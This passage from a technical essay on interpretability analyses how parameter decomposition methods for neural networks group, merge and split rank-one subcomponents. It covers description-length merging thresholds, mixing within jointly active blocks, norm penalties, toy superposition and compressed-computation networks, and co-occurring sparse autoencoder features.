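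The clustering procedure of Bushnaq and colleagues divides the subcomponents into $k$ groups and counts a group as active wherever at least one of its members is. A member is active where its causal importance exceeds a threshold, 0.01 by default. In a language model, every position in a text counts as a separate input. If group $i$ is active on $s_i$ inputs and has rank $r_i$, the total cost is

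$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big).$$

This is the 2025 cost summed over the data, with the number of groups $k$ in place of $C$.

Take two rank-one parts. Let $b$ be the number of inputs where both are active, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the numbers where only one of them is. Listed separately, they cost $(2b+a_1+a_2)(\log_2 k+\alpha)$. A merged group is active on $b+a_1+a_2$ inputs and has rank two, so it costs $(b+a_1+a_2)(\log_2 k+2\alpha)$, if one ignores the tiny difference between $\log_2 k$ and $\log_2(k-1)$. The merged group is cheaper when

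$$\alpha\,(a_1+a_2)<b\,\log_2 k.$$

Merging two rank-one parts into one component shortens the description of every input on which both are active, because the description names one component instead of two. If only one part is active on an input, merging adds a rank-one piece that the network doesn't need there. This never happens with parts that always act together, so the shortest description merges them.

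Bushnaq and colleagues define $s_{i,j}$ as the number of inputs where both groups are active, which is $b$ here, but in their formula for the change in description length it has to mean the number where either group is active, $b+a_1+a_2$. The either-active count follows from their definition of when a group is active, and it is the only one that gives their merging threshold. With the both-active count, merging two groups that are never active together would produce a group that is never active and adds nothing to the description length, so the least related groups would look like the best ones to merge.

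If the two parts are equally frequent and have a co-activation rate of $\mathrm{co}$, each is active alone on a share $1-\mathrm{co}$ of its inputs. The condition becomes

$$\alpha<\frac{\mathrm{co}}{1-\mathrm{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

which is the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues give. The right-hand side grows without limit as $\mathrm{co}$ approaches 1, as the two-part bit count implies.

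For nested parts, the rarer part is active on a share $q$ of the commoner part's inputs and never without it. Only the commoner part is ever alone, on a share $1-q$ of its inputs, so the condition loses its factor of two:

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\log_2 k.$$

The table gives the resulting thresholds for $k=10{,}000$, which is close to the 9,972 subcomponents that the 2026 decomposition used.

| $\alpha$ | Equally frequent parts merge if their co-activation rate is above | Nested parts merge if the rarer part's share of the commoner part's inputs is above |
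|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For example, suppose $\alpha=16$ and two parts are each active on 1,000 inputs. If they share 800 of those inputs, describing them takes about 58,600 bits separately and 54,300 merged, so the shortest description merges them. If they share only 600, merging adds about 4,800 bits, so they stay separate. The shortest description also merges a part for music that is active on 1,000 inputs with a part for jazz that is active on 600 of those, even though the data contain 400 examples of music without jazz.

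The shortest description can merge parts even when the data are enough to distinguish them. In the pair from the discussion of dictionaries, both parts are active together on 980 inputs, and each is active alone on another 10. Those 20 inputs are evidence that there are two parts, but the shortest description would list them separately only if $\alpha$ exceeded 651.

### What else moves the threshold

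The threshold for merging two parts depends on how many other parts there are. With $\alpha=16$, two equally frequent parts merge above a co-activation rate of 0.83 if the list has 100 entries, but above 0.62 if it has a million, even if the two parts themselves don't change. Names are longer in a longer list, so avoiding one saves more.

The co-activation rate needed for merging also depends on rank. For two equally frequent groups, $2\alpha$ in the condition becomes $\alpha(r_i+r_j)$, because an input that activates only one group must now include the whole of the other in its description. Two groups of rank eight need a co-activation rate above 0.95 to merge at $\alpha=16$. A single value of $\alpha$ can therefore merge two small mechanisms that are active together three quarters of the time and split a large one whose halves are active together nine times out of ten.

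The description length also doesn't account for how often parts would be active together by chance. Two parts that are each independently active on 90% of inputs have a co-activation rate of 0.9. At $\alpha=16$ they merge, even though knowing that one is active doesn't help predict whether the other is. This won't affect typical subcomponents in the 2026 decomposition, which are active at about 2% of positions on average, but it does affect very common ones.

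In a discussion of the 2026 method on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq and colleagues pointed to two rank-one subcomponents that are both active on almost every token. One is in a query matrix and the other is in a key matrix, and together they make the model attend to the previous token. According to the same discussion, training would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if they were all in use at every position. It should in theory be able to separate circuits that are used less constantly, because separating them lowers the training loss. But even if training correctly separates two independent circuits that are active at 90% of positions, the clustering step might merge them.

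The approximation $\log_2(k-1)\approx\log_2 k$ fails for very rare parts. Merging two groups shortens the list by one entry, which makes every remaining name slightly shorter. For $k=10{,}000$, each name shrinks by only 0.00014 bits, but with 205 names at each position, this saves about 0.03 bits per position across the whole dataset. Merging two unrelated rank-one parts adds 16 bits wherever one of them is active. If each is active at fewer than about one position in 1,100, the merge saves more bits than it adds. Under the full formula, which includes this saving, merging them would then shorten the description even if they never act together.

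### How the clustering runs

No one can check every way of dividing 10,000 subcomponents into groups. Bushnaq and colleagues start with each subcomponent in its own group and merge two groups at a time:

1. Compute how much the total cost would change for every possible pair of groups. There are about 50 million pairs at the start.
2. Rank the pairs from the largest saving to the largest increase.
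3. Pick a pair at random, with a probability that falls by a factor of $e^{-0.2}$ for each step down the ranking, and merge it.
4. Repeat until only one group remains.
5. Go back to the point where the change in cost from a merge crossed from negative to positive, and keep the groups from that point.

The random choice is meant to keep the procedure from getting stuck, as it could if it always chose the best pair, with a grouping that no single merge improves even though a better one exists. It takes the best pair about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time. However, the procedure can't undo a merge, and its stopping rule works reliably only if the change in cost crosses zero once. Random choices can break this condition, because a merge that raises the cost can come before one that lowers it.

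The procedure counts co-activation only at the same position in the text, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Attention compares a query computed at one position with keys computed at other positions, so the query and key halves of a single mechanism may be active in different places. Their example is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will come next. Its two halves might never work on the same computation at the same position. They would then have a low co-activation rate and stay in separate groups, so the procedure can split one mechanism while merging others.

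They also say that they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, so their groups may not be the best available. The thresholds in the table change a lot with $\alpha$, so a claim that two subcomponents belong to one component means little without the value of $\alpha$.

A more technical problem is that the procedure conservatively counts a group as active whenever any member is. When the effects of two pieces cancel, both count as active, but the pair might be removable as a unit. The merged component would then be active on fewer inputs than the procedure assumes, and merging would shorten the description more than the formula indicates. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could group the pieces during training, so that the removal tests apply to whole components.

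Separate experiments support co-activation as a signal for grouping. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner clustered the subcomponents of 20 published decompositions of small networks whose mechanisms were already known. Mayner gave each method the correct number of groups and scored the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Co-activation computed from the raw importance values scored 0.99. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 gave 0.98 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.76 at the 2026 paper's default threshold of 0.01, though the confidence interval for that last gap extends to zero. Fisher cosine, a measure based on how the subcomponents affect the output, did no better than chance.

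The ranking reversed on 27 decompositions that Mayner constructed with known groups. Co-activation was at chance there and Fisher cosine scored 0.36, so effects on the output can sometimes reveal groups that activity patterns miss. On the 67-million-parameter language model, where nobody knows the correct groups, the co-activation groups were again better. Removing the ones relevant to closing a bracket or choosing a possessive pronoun reduced the log-probability of the right token by 7 to 8 nats more than removing the groups from two gradient-based alternatives. (A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.)

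These results show that grouping by co-activation can reunite the pieces of one mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence that it keeps different mechanisms apart. In toy networks with sparse inputs, different mechanisms seldom activate together, so a method that always merged mechanisms that activate together could still score close to 1. In the language model, a group containing two mechanisms could pass the removal test as easily as a group containing one.

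*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaces the description length with the correlation between importance scores. The method links subcomponents in different layers whose scores rise and fall together, and recovered the known circuits of synthetic models. Correlation corrects for chance overlap, so two independent parts that are both active on 90% of inputs would have a correlation of about zero and no longer merge. But two parts that are active on exactly the same inputs, with importances of 0 or 1, have a correlation of 1. If both are active on every input, their scores never vary, so the correlation is undefined.

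### Whether the rank term follows from anything

Only the term $\alpha r_c$ keeps partly overlapping parts separate, and the 2025 argument for it has a gap. In *All of Alex Semendinger's Comments + Replies*, Semendinger questioned the premise that each rank-one piece needs its own score. A component is active or inactive as a whole, and the method gives it a single score. One name and one score should therefore be enough whatever the component's rank, so the description length of a merged pair would be $\log_2 C+\alpha$ instead of $\log_2 C+2\alpha$.

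Lucius Bushnaq, one of the paper's lead authors, agreed in part. The derivation is meant to encode each piece separately, and computing a component's score involves adding up the scores of its pieces, but the method doesn't require storing those individual scores. Bushnaq called this part of the mathematics "still kind of unsatisfying". If Bob calculates the scores and sends them to Alice, he could add them up first, unless Alice needs the individual scores for something other than running the reduced network. Bushnaq suggested that Alice might be studying the causal traces of the computation, but did not settle on an answer.

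There is an argument for separate scores. In his interview with Filan, Sharkey gave the example of a two-dimensional mechanism that handles the days of the week, which language models represent as points on a circle. One number is enough to indicate that this mechanism was active, but specifying an arbitrary position in the plane of the circle takes two. A receiver who wants to know what the component did, and not only whether it was active, might reasonably want one number per dimension. However, this assumes something about what the receiver wants to know that doesn't follow from the description length principle.

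In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues instead justify the term by imagining two kinds of receiver. One gets the full list of components once and after that needs only their names, at $\log_2 k$ bits each. The other sees a single input and has no list, so it needs the matrix entries themselves, and the message length grows in proportion to rank. In this version, $\alpha$ measures how much the second receiver matters relative to the first.

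This gives a real reason for charging by rank, but leaves the amount open. A subcomponent of one of the model's larger matrices consists of a vector with 768 entries and another with 3,072. At 16 bits per entry, transmitting it would take 61,440 bits. With the two receivers weighted equally, that would be the value of $\alpha$, and equally frequent parts would merge only above a co-activation rate of about 0.9999. A subcomponent of a query matrix has only 1,536 entries and should cost less than half as much, yet the formula charges the same $\alpha$ for both. (Whether rank is a good measure of simplicity at all is a further question.)

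Filan asked whether the description length principle could determine such settings by itself, as it can determine the degree of a polynomial to fit to data. Sharkey thought that one would have to fix some quantities by hand, such as the acceptable error, and expected to find at best a Pareto frontier, the set of decompositions that one can't improve in one respect without making them worse in another.

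The frontier shows which conclusions depend on $\alpha$. If two parts sometimes act separately, merging them reduces the number of active components but increases their total rank, so both decompositions can lie on the frontier, and which one has the shorter description depends on $\alpha$. If Semendinger's objection is right, the 0.71 threshold and all the others reflect someone's preference about how to weigh rank against number. Dropping the rank term would not help, because the decomposition with the shortest description would then be the whole network as one component.

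The objection does not change the result for parts that always act together. Merging two rank-one components into one rank-two component keeps the total rank the same and reduces the number of components by one, so the separate listing is not on the frontier for any value of $\alpha$. If each component has only one score, the saving from merging rises from $\log_2 C$ to $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits. The separate listing would be preferred only if a merged component were penalised more than its two halves combined. A penalty on rank cannot do this, because the rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks.

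## Why the pieces inside a jointly active block are not determined

The bit count favours merging, but the later methods mostly can't merge two mechanisms until the clustering step. They build everything from rank-one subcomponents, and the sum of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Two mechanisms that always act together should therefore be decomposed into two pieces, but those pieces may not match the original mechanisms.

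A jointly active block is a group of subcomponents that are active on exactly the same inputs. Within a block, the rank-one rule mostly prevents merging and the importance-minimality loss discourages splitting, but neither prevents mixing. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out that splitting a needed subcomponent in two raises the loss because both pieces have an importance near 1.

The rank-one rule allows two mechanisms to be merged when they take the same number as input, since their sum still has rank one. If one weight matrix uses a measure of how French a text is to favour both French words and French quotation marks, representing both effects with one subcomponent gives a lower loss than using two.

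### Mixing by an invertible matrix

Take a block of $r$ subcomponents $\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$ in one weight matrix. With the output vectors as the columns of $U$ and the input vectors as the columns of $V$, the block's sum is $UV^\top$. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $A$,

$$(UA)(VA^{-\top})^\top=UAA^{-1}V^\top=UV^\top.$$

The columns of $UA$ and $VA^{-\top}$ give $r$ new subcomponents with the same sum, so the faithfulness loss is unchanged. Where the block is active, the network runs on the same weights and needs at most $r$ of the new subcomponents, just as it needed $r$ of the old ones. This is the dictionary argument again, with the inner products of the input vectors and the layer's input in place of the coefficients.

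Every way of writing a rank-$r$ matrix as $r$ rank-one pieces comes from some such $A$. The losses can therefore determine the block's sum, the $r$-dimensional space it reads from and the $r$-dimensional space it writes to, but generally nothing finer. $A$ has $r^2$ entries, $r$ of which only rescale the vectors (doubling $\mathbf{u}_i$ and halving $\mathbf{v}_i$ gives the same piece). That leaves $r^2-r$ free numbers, which is 2 for a pair, 90 for ten pieces and 2,450 for fifty.

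The smallest example is the $2\times2$ identity matrix, which copies its input. One can split it along the axes,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

or along axes rotated by 45 degrees,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

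or obliquely, with output vectors that aren't perpendicular:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Given the input $(3,1)$, the axis pieces write $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the rotated pieces write $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the oblique pieces write $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Someone labelling the pieces could therefore describe the same matrix in three different ways, all accurate. In the first, each piece copies one number. In the second, one piece handles the average and the other the difference. In the third, one piece writes the difference to the first output and the other copies the second number to both outputs.

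Subcomponents can only mix with others in the same matrix. The query and key pieces that together attend to the previous token are both active almost everywhere, but they belong to different matrices, so no $A$ can mix them. If a block has no more than one subcomponent in any matrix, its pieces are determined, and the only open question is whether to group them.

### When removal tests can break the tie

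The tie is exact if, on every input where the block is inactive, no component built from its input and output spaces would affect the network's output. This holds, for example, if all the block's input vectors give zero on those inputs, because every mixture of them then gives zero too. It also holds trivially if the block is active on every input.

However, an inactive subcomponent need not be inert, because the definition only requires that removing it, in any combination with other inactive pieces, leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the identity block feeds two units that each turn their input $h$ into $\max(0,h-1)$. In the data, one unit's input exceeds 1 exactly when the other's does, so the axis pieces form a jointly active block. On one input where both pieces are inactive, the block receives $(0.8,-1.6)$ and both units output zero.

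The axis pieces write $(0.8,0)$ and $(0,-1.6)$ on this input. However much of each piece is removed, neither unit receives more than 1, so both pieces can have an importance of 0.

The rotated pieces write $(-0.4,-0.4)$ and $(1.2,-1.2)$. Removing only the first leaves the first unit with an input of 1.2, so it outputs 0.2 instead of zero. To keep the output at zero, the first piece needs an importance of at least 0.5. The oblique pieces write $(2.4,0)$ and $(-1.6,-1.6)$. Removing only the second makes the first unit output 1.4, so the second piece needs an importance of at least 0.875. The axis split now has the lowest importance-minimality loss because the network treats the two coordinates separately.

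This only works if the test removes the pieces separately. Multiplying the whole block by a number $m$ gives $(0.8m,-1.6m)$ under every split. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues observe that removing two rank-one pieces separately is a stricter test than removing them as one rank-two component, because it covers a two-dimensional range of weights rather than a line. They suggest grouping pieces during training, but here that would remove the only evidence that distinguishes the three splits.

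### Nested subcomponents are less free

Nesting leaves less room for mixing than there is in a dictionary, because the weight of a fully active subcomponent is fixed at 1. Replacing a parent $P$ and a child $Q$ with $(1-t)P$ and $Q+tP$ preserves their sum, but the new parent must also be enough by itself on inputs where only the parent is active, and $(1-t)P$ is too little.

What one can still do is move weights from the child to the parent if they have no effect on the parent-only inputs. Suppose both subcomponents are in the same matrix and the child's input vector $\mathbf{v}_2$ reads exactly zero whenever the parent acts alone. Then for any number $t$,

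$$\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top+\mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^\top=\mathbf{u}_1(\mathbf{v}_1+t\,\mathbf{v}_2)^\top+(\mathbf{u}_2-t\,\mathbf{u}_1)\mathbf{v}_2^\top.$$

On inputs where only the parent is active, the new parent behaves like the old one and the new child stays inactive. The data determine what the parent writes and what the child reads, but not what the parent reads or what the child writes. This leaves one free number, compared with two for a pair that is always active together.

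This freedom also disappears if the inactive child reads a nonzero value. Suppose that on a parent-only input the parent reads 2 and the child reads 0.5, and that the child's reading has no effect on the output. With $t=1$, the new parent reads 2.5 and writes a quarter too much along $\mathbf{u}_1$, a direction the network is using. The new child cancels the excess, so it can no longer be removed, and the number of active pieces rises.

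In a network that stores many features in few dimensions, inactive subcomponents usually pick up a little interference from the active features. This can't happen in a dictionary, where an inactive vector has a coefficient of exactly zero. Nested mechanisms may therefore be better determined in weights than in activations, but only if the training is precise enough for such small errors to affect the result.

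### Penalties on the size of the pieces

One could try to remove the remaining freedom by penalising the size of the pieces as well as their number. The size (or Frobenius norm) of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, this equals the length of $\mathbf{u}$ times the length of $\mathbf{v}$. The penalty raises each piece's size to a power $p$ and adds up the results.

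With $p=1$ this excludes the oblique split of the identity, whose pieces each have size $\sqrt2$, giving a total penalty of 2.83. The axis pieces and the rotated pieces all have size 1, so both splits have a total penalty of 2.

For other matrices, the relevant fact is the singular value decomposition. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose output vectors are perpendicular to each other and whose input vectors are too. The sizes of these pieces are the matrix's singular values, and no split has a smaller total size. But some other splits have the same total. The matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal has singular values of 3 and 1, and one can also write it as

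$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}3&\sqrt3\\\sqrt3&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}3&-\sqrt3\\-\sqrt3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both of these pieces have size 2. The split shares the singular values out evenly, and its total is still 4.

A power below 1 breaks this tie because it gives one large and one small piece a lower total penalty than two medium ones. At $p=0.5$ the penalty is $\sqrt3+1=2.73$ for the singular pieces and $2\sqrt2=2.83$ for the shared ones.

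| Matrix and split | Cost at $p=1$ | Cost at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, along the axes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Identity, rotated by 45 degrees | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Identity, oblique | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Diagonal 3 and 1, singular pieces | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| Diagonal 3 and 1, singular values shared out | 4.00 | 2.83 |

For any power between 0 and 1, the singular pieces have the lowest cost, and if the singular values are all different, no other split does as well. For the identity they are all equal, and the penalty can't choose between rotations. If one turns the input and output vectors by the same angle, the pieces keep their sizes and still add up to the identity. The same goes for any other penalty that depends only on sizes or singular values. This leaves one free angle in two dimensions, 45 in ten and 1,225 in fifty. (A penalty on the absolute values of the entries would choose the axes,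 but only because someone wrote the matrix in those coordinates.)

The attribution-based method has a penalty of this kind. Braun and colleagues wanted to penalise the total rank of the active components, but rank is a whole number and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They used the singular values instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},\qquad 0<p<1.$$

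Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is selected for input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$th singular value of the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$. The inner sum is a power of the Schatten norm. As $p$ approaches 0, each nonzero singular value's contribution approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank.

This penalty applies to whole components, which can have any rank. It depends only on each component's own singular values, so it can't distinguish between two splits of the same component. It also doesn't keep two components separate if they are always active together, because the penalty on a sum of matrices is never larger than the sum of their penalties. At $p=0.5$, the oblique pieces of the identity have a total penalty of 2.38 as separate components and 2 when merged. If the components are already the singular pieces, merging leaves the total penalty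 unchanged.

The penalty also tends to shrink the weights, because it can be lowered by making them smaller as well as by lowering their rank. This conflicts with the requirement that the components sum to the original weights. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the attribution-based method recovered weights at about 0.9 of their true length in toy models of superposition. The newer stochastic method has no such penalty, and its ratios were between 0.99 and 1.03. Dropping the penalty fixed the shrinkage, but it also left the stochastic method with no basis for choosing between different splits of a block that is active on every input.

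### Selecting an answer is not the same as finding the network's own

A penalty that always returns the same split can still return the wrong one. Imagine an engineer who builds a weight matrix out of two mechanisms that will always act together. One copies the first number to the first output, and the other copies the second number to both outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

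At $p=0.5$ the penalty is 2.19 for the engineer's pieces and 2.06 for the singular pieces, so every successful training run would return the singular pieces. These can't match both mechanisms, because singular pieces have to be perpendicular and the two mechanisms write in directions 45 degrees apart.

The singular pieces also depend on how strong the mechanisms are. In this example, the larger piece reads a direction 58 degrees from the one the first mechanism reads. Reducing the second mechanism to a tenth of its strength lowers the angle to 6 degrees, even though the first mechanism hasn't changed.

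Here the engineer knows the correct split because the mechanisms were separate before they were added together. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix as a whole, so a trained network may have no correct split. If it does have one, the evidence for it must come from something other than the block's sum and the inputs on which the block is active.

Cao and colleagues look for this evidence in the activations. Their method pairs each rank-one piece with one feature of a sparse autoencoder, so that the two are always active together, and trains the pieces and features jointly. The features must reconstruct the activations, and the active pieces must reproduce the weight matrix's output.

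They tested this on one matrix from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 32 pieces active per token. A second language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated one piece and one of which activated a different piece. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the rate for random guessing, for pieces from adversarial parameter decomposition. The average overlap between the tokens that activated two different pieces was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for adversarial parameter decomposition.

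The low overlap suggests that most pairs of pieces in that decomposition are far from jointly active. But two features that always occur together still have identical switches, so an invertible matrix can mix their pieces without changing the output. The switches determine when each piece acts but leave what it reads and writes undetermined. Cao and colleagues also drop the requirement that the pieces sum to the original matrix, because they found that the extra losses had mixed or negative effects. This leaves the pieces even less constrained in directions that seldom occur in the data.

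### An identity matrix hidden in a toy network

In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed two networks that each contain a jointly active block by design. They started from a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to squeeze many features through few dimensions and then restore them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One version has five features in two dimensions and the other has 40 in ten. Each feature is present with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and has a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of $W$ matters only when its feature is present, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. They then inserted an identity matrix between $W$ and $W^\top$, which doesn't change what the network computes but gives the method one more matrix to decompose.

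The experiment examined splitting. A transcoder, a sparse auxiliary network trained to imitate a layer, can keep dividing a linear map into more and more specialised features as it gets bigger. Parameter decomposition shouldn't do this, because its pieces have to sum to the original matrix.

In the smaller network, the method found five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the identity, although it had 20 available for $W$ alone. In the larger network, it found 40 for $W$ and ten for the identity. In both networks, the columns of $W$ and their best-matching subcomponents pointed in the same directions, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. The attribution-based method failed to recover the mechanisms. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* calls the pieces of the identity "the minimum needed to represent the identity transformation".

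That is the right number of pieces, but the count gives no information about their directions. The similarity scores cover only $W$, where each column is identifiable because the features are active independently of one another. The identity matrix has no correct directions to compare the pieces with.

The tie inside the identity block isn't quite exact, however. About 90% of the smaller network's nonempty inputs contain a single feature. On those inputs, the activation vector lies along one of five directions. If one piece of the identity reads a direction perpendicular to a feature, it reads zero when that feature appears alone, and the network needs only the other piece.

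The best splits use two of the five feature directions as their output vectors. A single feature then needs one piece if it is among the chosen two and two pieces otherwise, for an average of 1.6 instead of 2. There are ten such splits, and they are equally good if all the features are equally common and equally easy to restore. Minimality then reduces infinitely many choices to ten but doesn't determine a unique one, and each of the ten gives two features a special role even though the network treats all five alike.

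### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second network contains a much larger block. Braun and colleagues had introduced it as a model of compressed computation, because it has to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. It receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each present with probability 1%, and for each input $x_i$ it should output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ then reads them into 50 neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the results back to the 1,000-dimensional space. The inputs also bypass the neurons through a direct connection, which supplies the $x_i$ term.

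The attribution-based method had found 100 components, one for each input, and each included part of both matrices. In $W_{\text{in}}$, the stochastic method likewise found 100 subcomponents, one for each input. In $W_{\text{out}}$, it found 50 subcomponents, many of which were active even when only one input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single rank-50 component that takes up the entire matrix.

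They believe the earlier result for $W_{\text{out}}$ was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, the fixed number of active components. This is plausible because a component active on every input always takes up one of the $k$ places. If $k$ allows only for the inputs that are present, the method has to distribute $W_{\text{out}}$ among the components for those inputs.

There is also a geometric reason why the two matrices differ. For one subcomponent per input to be enough, each must read its own input and read zero from all the others. That is possible only if the activation vectors that the inputs produce are linearly independent. One hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are, so $W_{\text{in}}$ can have 100 cleanly separated pieces. By the time the signal reaches $W_{\text{out}}$ there are only 50 neurons, and no more than 50 vectors can be linearly independent in 50 dimensions.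 One hundred pieces would have to interfere with each other. (In the same way, five features in two dimensions can't each have a private piece of the identity matrix.)

The 50 subcomponents of $W_{\text{out}}$ looked noisy because each responded to many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that they "need not align with any particular basis", and that this doesn't matter because they are always active together and add up to the right matrix. That is correct as long as one treats the block as a unit. But 2,450 numbers inside the block are arbitrary, so a researcher who studied one subcomponent by itself would mostly be studying an effect of the random initialisation.

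The researchers also spread the neurons over two or three layers. The output matrices again formed one block, of rank 50 across two layers and rank 51 across three (the three-layer network has 102 inputs and 51 neurons). Pieces in different matrices can't mix, so these blocks have fewer arbitrary numbers than a single-layer block of similar size. There are 1,200 for two layers of 25 neurons and 816 for three layers of 17. The results for these networks varied with the random seed.

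The block in the one-layer network also depended on the weight of the importance-minimality loss. When this weight was too high, $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one subcomponent per input, although many of these also had small importances for other inputs. The main importances fell far below 1, and the output error was high.

In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to the function that produced the importances. Its output was meant to stop at 0, but a function that is flat below 0 gives no gradient to learn from there, so they had given it a slight slope. A raw score of −10 therefore became an importance of −0.1, and the random multiplier could then fall anywhere between −0.1 and 1. A negative multiplier subtracts a piece instead of removing it, which tests the network on weights that no removal could produce. The splitting largely disappeared when they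 cut the importances off at 0 and kept the slope only for computing gradients.

The spurious result closely resembled the attribution-based one, with about one piece of $W_{\text{out}}$ per input. Someone comparing the two methods at that setting might have taken their agreement as confirmation, even though one probably had too small a $k$ and the other had negative multipliers.

### What the toy network computes

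The comparison also assumes that the network really does compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that it probably doesn't. The embedded inputs aren't exactly perpendicular, so the direct connection leaks a little of each input into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training this network is equivalent to training a simpler one, without the embedding or the direct connection, on the target

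$$\mathbf{y}=\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{x})+M\mathbf{x},$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs together. Nobody had intended $M$ to be part of the task.

A network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature when $M$ is zero. The original network has a lower loss on sparse inputs, which had seemed to show that its neurons were shared among all 100 functions. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, this advantage vanished. A network trained with the mixing also returned to 0.0833 when they continued its training without it. For small amounts of mixing, more mixing lowered the loss. These results suggest that the original network achieves its lower loss by fitting $M$.

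They also found that the neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space corresponding to the positive eigenvalues of $M$. This fits a rank-50 output block better than 100 separate mechanisms. It also undermines the use of this network as a test case. The method finds one subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ for each of the 100 inputs, which shows that it can separate inputs that appear independently but doesn't prove that the network has one mechanism per input. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully reverse-engineer the network, so there is no complete account to check the decomposition against.

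*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides a better test case. It removes the direct connection and trains the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalises large errors more, so the network no longer does better by ignoring half the functions. The resulting network computes all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half of them has about 28 times the loss.

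Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve of these sets. The network's output matrix is almost exactly a rescaled version of the input matrix's pseudoinverse, which is the matrix that comes closest to undoing the input matrix. In every case tested, placing one input's activation strengths on another input's neurons made the second input's output the largest.

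Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition methods on this network. The right decomposition of the input matrix seems clear, because each of its 100 columns serves one input. It is less clear for the output matrix, which one can describe either as a single linear map of rank 50 or as 100 separate readouts, one per output.

With about two inputs present at a time, the second description needs far fewer active pieces. But the sets of neurons overlap, so each unneeded readout picks up some interference, and removing that readout changes the output slightly. The description a decomposition returns will probably depend on how heavily it penalises active pieces compared with this error in the output. If it returns the single map, the 50 pieces inside will be as arbitrary as in the original network.

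## Co-occurring features in sparse autoencoders

A feature in an activation vector can vary in strength from one input to the next, unlike a fully active component of a weight decomposition. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on this strength. When two features always appear together, such a penalty can make a single decomposition the best where several would tie if only the number of active parts were counted, though that decomposition may still be wrong.

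In this literature, a feature is a direction that the network uses to represent a concept. A latent is one entry of the autoencoder's code, together with the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the latents' activations. The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every direction and halving every activation.

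### Two features that are always present

Two perpendicular features of length 1 can be drawn as the axes of a plane. If they always have equal strength, every input is a multiple of $(1,1)$. Two latents along the axes reconstruct $(1,1)$ with activations of 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs it with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so minimising the penalty merges the features. The same happens for strengths $a$ and $b$ in any fixed ratio, since $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is less than $a+b$ when both are positive.

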